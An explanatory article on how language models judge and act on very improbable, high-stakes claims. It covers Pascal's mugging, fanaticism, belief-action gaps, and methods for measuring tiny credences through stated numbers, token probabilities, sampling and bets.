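# How language models judge and act on extraordinary, very improbable claims

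## Why are extraordinary claims a hard case for a language model?

Some claims are almost certainly false but would matter enormously if they were true, such as a stranger's claim that he can work miracles or a pamphlet's prediction of the date the world will end. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much attention such claims deserve. The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them what is true and companies increasingly let them act as agents that spend money on someone's behalf.

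Suppose an agent orders supplies for a small office from a budget of 200 dollars. It receives an email whose sender claims to have powers from outside our universe and threatens to use them to kill a trillion people who live elsewhere unless the agent transfers five dollars by midnight. Almost anyone would say that the claim is not at all likely to be true and that the agent shouldn't pay. The reasoning behind that answer is harder to write down, because the probability that the claim is true is very low but not quite zero.

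A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard theory of choice under risk combines credences with stakes. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example in which Charity A saves one life for certain, while Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. Charity B will probably save nobody, but its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so it is the better option under the theory.

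Few people object to that calculation, but applied to the email, it favors paying. If the agent's credence in the threat is one in a billion, and paying would avert it, then refusing leads to 1,000 expected deaths, while paying costs five dollars. A lower credence can reverse this result, but only until the sender writes again and threatens more lives.

The usual test of whether a credence of one in a billion was reasonable is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities someone gives and how often such claims turn out true. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the textbook case, in which a calibrated forecaster who assigns 80 percent to many propositions finds that 80 percent of them are true. Nobody can check calibration for a single email, because it describes a batch of claims. Checking it at one in a billion would require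 billions of comparable claims.

### Pascal's mugging

The email is a variant of a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers in which each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

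Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is enormous but has a very short description. He had in mind an agent that favours simple hypotheses, as the universal prior does by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. A few more symbols make the mugger's claim only slightly less credible to such an agent, but they multiply the stakes beyond anything one could write out. If 3↑↑↑↑3 is multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1, the result is still, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

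He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. A person would laugh the mugger off, but he worried that a program built to calculate complexities and probabilities would act on whatever result it got, and that the tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths would outweigh everything else in the calculation. He wondered whether people have an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, or whether they ignore very small probabilities, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

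One commenter on the post objected that refusing is as likely to save the people as to kill them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. That is a weak reason, but with stakes this large it is enough to stop the two possibilities from cancelling.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade his victim to hand over his wallet. The victim is the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected value, values two happy days twice as much as one, and neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. His wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger first offers to repay him with more money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a thousand, but when the offer rises to 2,000 times the wallet's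 contents, he lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger both has the powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing these odds, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, minus the one day given up. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

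The order of events matters a lot here. Pascal commits to a credence that covers *any* promise, however extravagant, before he hears how large the promise is. When the offer was ordinary money, he had sensibly let his doubts grow with the amount. Much of the dispute is about whether his doubts could have kept growing as fast as an offer can.

The name "Pascal's mugging" recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite cost. A well-known objection to the wager is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and when all the stakes are infinite it is easy to argue that they cancel. The mugger's stakes are finite, as Bostrom has him insist. Finite quantities of different sizes do not cancel unless the probabilities match exactly, so doubts about infinity do not resolve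 the problem. For this reason, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, treats the mugging as separate from the paradoxes of infinity.

The mugging also differs from a lottery with long odds. A lottery's odds follow from the number of tickets, so buyer and seller can agree on them. In the mugging, the victim has to estimate the probability himself, with no record of past cases, and the mugger can name any prize he likes once he has heard the estimate.

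It matters a little whether the mugger threatens or promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post, points out that a standing policy of ignoring blackmail resolves Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger makes a threat. The policy doesn't apply to Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a trade that would benefit both sides if he told the truth.

### Fanaticism

A theory that sides with the mugger once the stakes are high enough is, in the philosophers' word, fanatical. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives the exact definition. Take any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v. Fanaticism holds that there is some finite value V large enough to make the first of these options better than the second:

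- L(risky): value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise
- L(safe): value v for certain

Expected value theory implies fanaticism, since any V greater than v/ε is large enough. But a single choice can't show whether an agent is fanatical. The definition covers every ε, so an agent that pays a mugger at odds of one in a million might still refuse at lower odds, whatever the reward. And if an agent turns down one offer, a larger V might have changed its decision.

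Many people find fanaticism absurd, and Wilkinson shares that intuition. The two main ways to avoid it are to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero and to limit how much any outcome can count. Both have serious drawbacks. In one story from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, but after some 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is below one in 10²¹. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must refuse one of these trades and hold that, from that point on, no payoff is large enough to make up for reducing the chance of getting it by a thousandth. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson adds that his opponents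 must either rank some gambles differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor, or let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in payoff.

This does not settle the matter in the mugger's favour. The same essay shows that two principles that support other arguments for fanaticism contradict each other once gambles with infinitely many outcomes are allowed. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) explores another defence, in which Pascal allows for the chance that he has miscalculated his expected utilities.

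So there is no agreed right answer to judge a model's choices against, and human behaviour is a poor substitute. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

### What kind of thing is being mugged

Yudkowsky was imagining a machine that works out probabilities and acts on them. A language model is instead a function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about Harry Potter not knowing how to do something to the Horcruxes. "Destroy" might get 20 percent, "find" 7 percent, and "sandwich" 0.003 percent. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities,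 adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on vast amounts of internet text, adjusting its hundreds of billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

A model trained only in this way continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes it respond in the manner of an assistant. Developers commonly add a stage that rewards preferred answers, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what the ideal result of that stage would be:

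new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original. Among the answers the model could already give, this stage raises the probability of those that score well. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, then generate the answer from text that includes that reasoning.

No step in this process gives the model a credence, or degree of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that a model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. A quite probable continuation of a fantasy novel is that a wizard raises his staff and the sea parts, but that probability has no bearing on how real seas behave. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated about which words follow which and still give a high probability to a false statement.

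A language model also has no built-in step that multiplies payoffs by probabilities. If it behaves as though it maximised expected value, that is because training happened to produce that behaviour, and training could have produced something else. Developers who reward sensible-sounding answers may end up with a model that rejects anything resembling a scam, regardless of the expected value.

Whether language models have credences is unsettled. Keeling and Street find it plausible but think the evidence is inconclusive. A more practical question is whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social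 science experiments. They then tried to reconstruct a model's answers in each case from a single number, read as its degree of belief. For the most capable models, this explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation. That is a good reason to use the word "credence" for such models, at least for everyday uncertainties. The chance that a given player in a small group is the werewolf is far higher than one in a quadrillion, so extraordinary claims may be a different matter.

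### Probability and choice

The office email raised two questions that need separate answers for a language model. The first is what probability the model gives to the claim, and the second is whether its choices follow from that probability.

A model can fail at judging a claim's probability or at acting on that judgment, without failing at both. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker may sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs and act on them consistently, while a language model may state probabilities that have little to do with what governs its decisions. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60 percent probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins two dollars for each dollar staked, the model's own estimate implies an expected profit of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.80 dollars per dollar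 staked.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the same kind of split between belief and action in a task without betting. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then walked into it anyway. They also used the model's internal activity and past moves to estimate how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the model's apparent beliefs. In this setting, reasoning before acting brought the model's actions closer to its apparent beliefs, reducing the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though its apparent beliefs about where it stood became vaguer.

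A model's refusal to pay a Pascal's mugger doesn't by itself show how the model reached that decision. Research on the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with infinite expected value, faces the same difficulty. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) cautions that a model may bid as a person would without deciding as a person does. To tell the possible ways of deciding apart, one has to vary the odds and the stakes and see how the model's choices change.

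A model might have a probability floor, a minimum probability above zero that it assigns to any claim, however absurd. Suppose the floor is one in a million and the model chooses by expected value. A threat to kill ten million people then amounts to ten expected deaths, so the mugger doesn't need the enormous numbers that Yudkowsky writes in up-arrow notation. Without a floor, a model that chose by expected value would still pay if the threat were large enough, unless its credence shrank at least as fast as the claimed stakes grew.

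Under small-probability neglect, the model gives a probability of one in a billion when asked but chooses as if it were zero. Making the threat larger would not change its choice, but evidence that raised the probability above some threshold would. A model may also refuse as a matter of policy, because the message looks like fraud or because its instructions cover buying printer paper and not paying ransoms. It would then refuse whatever the probability and the stakes, and might well refuse even if the threat were real.

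## How can a model's credence be measured when it is very small?

A probability floor and small-probability neglect predict different behaviour from the office agent, but testing either prediction requires knowing how likely the agent thinks the threat is. Researchers can measure this in four ways. They can ask the model for a probability, read the probabilities it gives to the words "true" and "false", ask the same question many times and count the answers, or offer bets and find the odds at which the model changes sides. People developed these methods for claims that could easily be either true or false, and each method has its own problems when the probability is one in a million or lower.

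### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely a claim is and treat its answer as its credence. This assumes that the model has a credence, can express it as a number, and reports it faithfully.

A model can't report a credence more precisely than the answer scale allows. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models interpret expressions such as "improbable" and "almost certain", uses a common format, a single number between 0 and 100, where 0 stands for an event that never happens. If the answers are whole numbers, the smallest credence a model can report above "never" is 1 in 100. A model that rounds correctly has to answer 0 for any credence below half a percent, so it gives the same answer for one in a thousand and one in a quadrillion. In the office agent's case, where a trillion lives are threatened, an answer of 0 implies no expected deaths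 and an answer of 1 implies ten billion.

Allowing decimals removes this limit in principle, since a model can then write 0.0000001 percent, but it may not use the extra precision. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and popular misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer on scales that ran from 0–5 up to 0–100. On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply on a 0–20 scale. That scale is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't help with the office email, because its smallest step above zero is 5 percent.

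Some researchers ask a model for several estimates and a weight for each. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a model gave estimates of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925 percent, and the model gave 2 percent when asked for a single figure.

The two agree well here, but the largest estimates contribute disproportionately to a mean like this one. The 5 percent estimate has a tenth of the weight and supplies about a quarter of the total. The effect is much stronger at smaller probabilities. If a model put a weight of 0.9 on one in a billion and 0.1 on one in a thousand, the mean would be about one in 10,000. Averaging the exponents instead gives 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−3) = −8.4, or roughly one in 250 million. The ordinary mean is right if the estimates are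 rival hypotheses about the true chance. Averaging the exponents makes more sense if they are noisy readings of one underlying credence, but the model's output doesn't show which case applies.

### Reading token probabilities

The second method doesn't wait for the model to write anything. The researcher enters a prompt such as "The sender of this email can kill a trillion people. True or false?" and reads the probability of "True" as the next token. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

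p(token k) = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential of any number is positive, so a softmax output is never exactly zero. If "True" and "False" were the only options, the probability of "True" at T = 1 would depend only on the gap between their scores. It would be one in a million if "True" scored 13.8 below "False", and one in a billion if it scored 20.7 below. Computers can store such probabilities as logarithms to avoid rounding them down to zero, so there is almost no lower limit on what this method can measure when the full scores are available.

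But a model's probability of writing "True" is not its credence in the claim. Keeling and Street consider several rules for converting one into the other and reject them all. Equating the credence with the probability of "yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the claim. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words doesn't work either, because the model gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so "yes", "no" and their synonyms don't sum to 1. Dividing the affirmative total by the combined affirmative and negative total ignores "unlikely" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

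These problems get worse as the probabilities shrink. If "True" and "triangle" both have a probability of about one in a million, the figure for "True" may only reflect the background probability of irrelevant words. The order of the options can also matter. Lovering et al. (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, found that gpt-4o-mini often picks the first of two options in a prompt, regardless of the probabilities the prompt implies, while Llama-3.1-8B often picks the second. If swapping "true" and "false" in the question changed the gap between their scores by 4.6, the implied odds would change by a factor of about 100.

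Temperature has an even larger effect. A probability of one in a million at T = 1 becomes about one in a thousand at T = 2 and one in a trillion at T = 0.5, with no change to the model. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1 is the least arbitrary choice because training typically uses it.

Credence is also harder to measure when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written that the email is plainly a scam, it will almost certainly answer "False", and the probability of "True" at that point mostly reflects the sentence before it. The overall probability of "True" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and in practice researchers have to estimate it by sampling.

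### Sampling many answers and counting

The third method is to ask the model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count how often it gives each answer. In Keeling and Street's example, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, so one might infer that its credence is about 95 percent. This method assumes that the spread of answers matches the strength of the belief.

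For an extraordinary claim the count will usually be zero, which still gives an upper limit. If the model says "true" at a rate r, the chance of seeing no "true" in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model never answers "true" in a thousand samples, we can conclude only that its rate of "true" answers is probably below 0.3 percent, the 95 percent upper bound. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million answers with no "true" among them, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion.

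Sampling settings can also produce an estimate of zero when the model's credence is above zero. At a temperature close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95 percent and "False" has a probability of 99 percent, "True" will never appear. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and no top-p cut-off.

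*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the very small chance that a randomly drawn input makes a small model produce a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. The other method fits a probability distribution to the model's scores and extrapolates. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), estimates the same kind of probability for values between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

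*BEAVER* (2025) comes closer to measuring very small credences. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt meets some condition, such as affirming the claim. The user sets the probability below which the calculation may leave a response unresolved.

Even an exact figure would measure the chance that the model gives an answer, which can be far from its credence. Someone who thinks a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and must answer "true" or "false", will say "false" every time. Training that rewards preferred answers can push a model the same way. Under the formula for the ideal result of that training, an extra reward of 10β for "False" divides the odds of "True" by about 22,000, even if the model has learned nothing about the claim.

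### Inferring a credence from bets

A bet asks for a choice, and the researcher works backwards from it. Suppose bet A pays an amount A if the claim is true, and bet B pays an amount B if it is false. A bettor with credence p who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them when

p × A = (1 − p) × B, so p = B / (A + B)

The researcher offers the model a choice between a bet that pays if the claim is false and one that pays if it is true, then holds one payoff fixed and varies the other to find where the model's choice switches. The formula that converts this switching point into a credence has no lower limit. A bettor with a credence of one in a billion would be indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if the claim is false and one that pays 999,999,999 if it is true.

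*Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, a blog post by kosti, describes a small personal experiment in which models chose between two bets on a roll of a 1,024-sided die. Bet A paid 50 if the die landed on a prime number, and bet B paid a varying amount if it didn't. The prompt told the models to act as perfectly rational gamblers, maximise their expected winnings and reply with a single letter, without reasoning. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the chance of a prime is about 0.168, and a bettor who follows the instructions should prefer B once it pays more than about 10.09.

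Claude Sonnet 4 switched only when the payout on B was about 0.005, which implies a probability of around 1 in 10,000. A bettor with that switching point prefers an 83 percent chance of winning 0.01 to a 17 percent chance of winning 50. The implied probability was off by a factor of more than a thousand, yet all the models gave close estimates when kosti asked them directly for the probability of a prime, again without reasoning. kosti attributes this to most of the models sticking to the safe bet when they couldn't reason.

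The test provides limited evidence because it used one event, one prompt and a few tries per model at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the opposite direction, betting as if there were more primes than there are. Still, the test shows a danger in inferring credences from bets. Sonnet 4's bets alone would have suggested a tiny credence, when it was probably just choosing the bet it was more likely to win.

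### When the value of the payoff is unknown

The formula also assumes that a payoff of a billion is worth a billion times as much as a payoff of 1. Suppose an agent values money by its square root and has a credence of one in a million. It switches from a near-certain payoff of 1 to the improbable payoff A when 10⁻⁶ × √A = 1, which makes A a trillion. A researcher who assumed that the agent valued money in proportion to its amount would infer a credence of one in a trillion. Payoffs in lives are harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the model values them. If the office agent refuses to pay, then on the expected-value account its credence multiplied by the value it gives the threatened lives is less than the value it gives to five dollars. A researcher can't tell from the refusal whether the credence or the value given to the lives is small.

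Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tackled the problem of unknown values in medical diagnosis. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, descriptions of patients and asked each for the probability of a condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the choices, on the assumption that

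probability of choosing an action ∝ exp(−expected cost of that action)

We can recover only the ratios of the losses. For example, if a model that couldn't defer switched from "not ill" to "ill" at a stated probability of 20 percent, it would be treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected losses from the two answers would be equal at that probability (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4).

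The costs inferred in this way matched between 61 and 82 percent of the models' decisions. When asked what costs they were using, the models gave answers that matched only 24 to 60 percent, so one can't simply ask a model how much it values an outcome. Putting a probability into the prompt also changed the inferred costs, and the models acted as though deferring had a higher cost. Testing a model with gambles that state the odds may therefore change what it appears to value.

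The study takes stated probabilities as given and infers values from them. A researcher studying the office email wants to infer the credence instead, and would need to know the values already. If the stated credence in a threat is a thousand times too high, the inferred value of the threatened lives will be about a thousand times too low. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise of about 10 percent in the stated probabilities changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. That is reassuring for diagnosis, but a stated credence in magical powers could be wrong by far more.

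A standard method from decision theory measures credence without needing to know how much the model values the prize. The model chooses between two bets. One pays a thousand dollars if the claim turns out to be true, and the other pays a thousand dollars if one particular ticket wins a lottery with N tickets. Because the prize is the same, the N at which the model is indifferent between the bets gives a credence of 1/N. The method works only if the model accepts the stated lottery odds and the claim can be settled while the prize is still worth having, which rules out bets on the end of the world.

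### Are these numbers credences?

Keeling and Street conclude that most researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally. Their main evidence is that developers say they want honest models, which report their own confidence, and distinguish this from imitating a well-calibrated person. On this view, a model's numbers could pass every calibration test and still not be its credences.

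Many economists use "credence" differently, to mean whatever number makes sense of an agent's choices. On this view, an agent needs only to bet consistently to have one. Keeling and Street don't think language model researchers mean this, because those researchers cite stated confidence and repeated answers as evidence, and neither is a choice between options.

Some evidence suggests that a credence may instead be a real state inside the model. Researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones better than chance, using only a model's internal activity. Keeling and Street reply that the probes might be detecting something other than belief, and that a signal for truth need not come in degrees. The second reply matters most for extraordinary claims, because a signal that separates true statements from false ones might be identical for claims with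 probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion.

Finally, they question whether the methods would track credences even if models have them. One reason is that a model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so it could have given a different number. Repeating the question largely solves this problem, as they acknowledge. They also point out that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the spread of answers follow the credence. This objection is harder to answer, though Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting a model's answers from a single number partly addresses it. The events they studied were much more likely, however.

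### Choosing a scale and comparing methods

It makes sense to ask a model to state very small credences as "1 in N" or as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In base 10, the log-odds are about −6 for one in a million and about −9 for one in a billion, so whole numbers are enough to distinguish them. The table shows what the same probabilities mean for each of the other methods.

| Probability | Log-odds (base 10) | Gap between the scores of "False" and "True" at T = 1 | Answers with no "true" needed for a 95% bound | Payoff on the claim that balances 1 against it |
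|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2 | 4.6 | 300 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −4 | 9.2 | 30,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a million | −6 | 13.8 | 3 million | 999,999 |
| 1 in a billion | −9 | 20.7 | 3 billion | 999,999,999 |

No published study appears to have compared percentages with log-odds or "1 in N" as formats for language models to state their credences. Dai and Wang varied only linear scales. Some evidence about people comes from a survey of the public related to a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that asking the public for odds instead of percentages made their estimates six orders of magnitude lower. Another commenter suspected that the difference came mainly from very unlikely examples shown alongside the question. An employee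 of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it was smaller for the experts and forecasters.

A scale that allows answers as low as one in a billion may also pull answers towards that value. Models may handle an unfamiliar scale badly, too. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence between 3 and 38, as many as 21 percent of one model's answers fell clearly outside the range. It is safer to use at least two scales and to give examples at both ends, such as a coin toss and a lottery win. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of responses at the ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups he tested.

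*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of model agents that had to solve a maze together, though each saw a different version of it. The agents exchanged either proposed moves or probabilities. In some cases the agents stated the probabilities themselves, and in others the researchers estimated them from counts over repeated runs. The stated probabilities were often no more useful than the moves until the researchers corrected them using known results. Nobody has enough known results to make the same correction for a probability of one in a billion.

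One way to check a method without known results is to measure the model's probability that the sender has magical powers, then its probability that he has them *and* a fair coin, tossed separately, lands heads ten times in a row. The second probability should be 1,024 times smaller. If the method gives nearly the same number for both, it can't distinguish probabilities that small for that model, and its figure for the original claim is at best a rough upper limit.

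## Do models have a smallest probability they will report?

A model can fail the coin-toss check in three ways. If it answers 1 percent both with and without the tosses, it may have a probability floor of 1 percent. If it answers 0 both times, it is reporting exactly 0 instead of a small probability. If it answers 5 percent both times, it may tend to give round numbers.

A researcher can tell these habits apart by asking about a series of less and less likely claims. With a floor, the answers level off above zero. With a jump, they drop to 0 at some point and stay there. With clustering on round numbers, they go down in steps, and similar steps appear in the middle of the scale. Rounding can still look like a jump or a floor, though, because a model that uses only multiples of 5 has to answer either 0 or 5 when its credence is 1 percent.

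Each habit causes a different error in an expected-value calculation. Suppose the office agent can insure against a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million dollars. The expected loss is 100 dollars, so a policy that costs 50 dollars is a good buy. An agent with a floor of 1 percent would calculate an expected loss of 10,000 dollars and might pay nearly that much for the policy. An agent that jumps to 0 would calculate no expected loss and pay nothing. Rounding causes larger relative errors at low probabilities. Rounding 52 percent to 50 lowers the expected loss by about 4 percent, while rounding 3 percent to 5 raises it by two-thirds.

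These habits also affect how a model updates on new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed factor. If the evidence is a thousand times likelier when the claim is true, a credence of one in a billion rises to about one in a million, but a credence at a floor of 1 percent rises to 91 percent. A credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

### Answers near the ends of the scale

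In an October 2026 study comparing single estimates with sets of five weighted estimates, Jhang counted how often models answered near 0 or 100. He gave each model a photograph's caption and asked how likely a statement about the scene was, sometimes after adding a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Single estimates could include decimals, and he reduced each set of five to its weighted mean. He planned 23,400 queries across 15 combinations of model and settings.

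He counted any answer of 5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more, as an endpoint response. Because this range includes much more than exact answers of 0 or 100, his rates can't show whether a model has a floor or jumps to 0. They do show how often models give extreme answers to questions about everyday scenes. The weighted format reduced these rates by between 6.5 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 39.1 points (Qwen3.5-4B). The table shows the rates for seven configurations and how many points, on average, an added sentence moved the estimate in the right direction.

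| Model | Near the ends, single estimate | Near the ends, five weighted estimates | Movement, single estimate | Movement, five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
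| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |

Part of the drop in endpoint responses under the weighted format is arithmetic, so the drop does not show that a more moderate credence lies behind each extreme answer. If a model puts a weight of 0.9 on 2 percent and 0.1 on 40 percent, the mean is 5.8 percent, which does not count as an endpoint response even though the estimate with the most weight does. Two small models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also became much less responsive to evidence.

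Brief reasoning had a smaller effect in the same direction. In an exploratory test, Jhang asked two older OpenAI models for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single estimate. The share of answers near the ends of the scale fell from 13.3 to 8.7 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 18.0 to 10.7 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

Some models report a probability of exactly 0. One caption described two college football players in a game. Gemma 4 26B gave the accompanying statement 80 percent, but gave it 0 percent when the prompt added, as a fact, that the players were all ten years old. When the prompt instead added that *someone said* they were ten, the model gave 100 percent. Each answer came from a separate conversation, so these answers don't test whether the model could revise its own 0. But they show that a stated 0 can depend on a few words in the prompt and doesn't necessarily mean the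 model has firmly ruled out the claim.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with people. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, contains 210 pairs of a situation and a possible effect. For example, a drought is paired with the crops dying and with the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each effect 30 times.

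The models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. People's ratings clustered at both ends and around the middle, but many fell in between. Models and people agreed most about effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely. On a sample of 30 items, giving the models more room to reason did not significantly change their typical ratings.

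These ratings can't show how a model would treat a claim with a probability of one in a million. Every effect in the original questions was meant to be at least slightly plausible. The rating guide given to both people and models described 0 as "absolutely no chance" and 1 to 5 as "almost no chance". A one-in-a-million claim fits neither label, so even a model with very precise credences would have to show either a jump or a floor in its ratings.

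### Low probabilities in words

People and models often express low probabilities in words instead of numbers. The August 2026 study *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to give the probability that each of 11 expressions described, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It repeated each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. Models gave higher numbers than people for every kind of expression except the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

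Pairs of opposites show roughly how large the effect is for the lowest phrases. If "unlikely" and "likely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

If the models' higher ratings were split evenly between the two phrases in each pair, the models would rate "unlikely" about 5 points higher than people do, "improbable" about 4 points higher and "very unlikely" about 1 point higher. The split may be uneven, because the excess was about 2.1 points larger for negative phrases than for positive ones. However, the statistical evidence for this difference was weak, and the difference was no longer significant when models explained their answers.

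An inflation of a few points is far too small to create a floor by itself, and it is little evidence of how models handle a probability of one in a million. The models' answers for "impossible" were very close to 0 and hardly varied, so nothing in general prevents a model from writing a number that low, though the prompt's definition of 0 made this easy. Even so, when GPT-5.4 nano was asked to explain itself, some of its answers put "impossible" at 50 percent, and one put it at 90.

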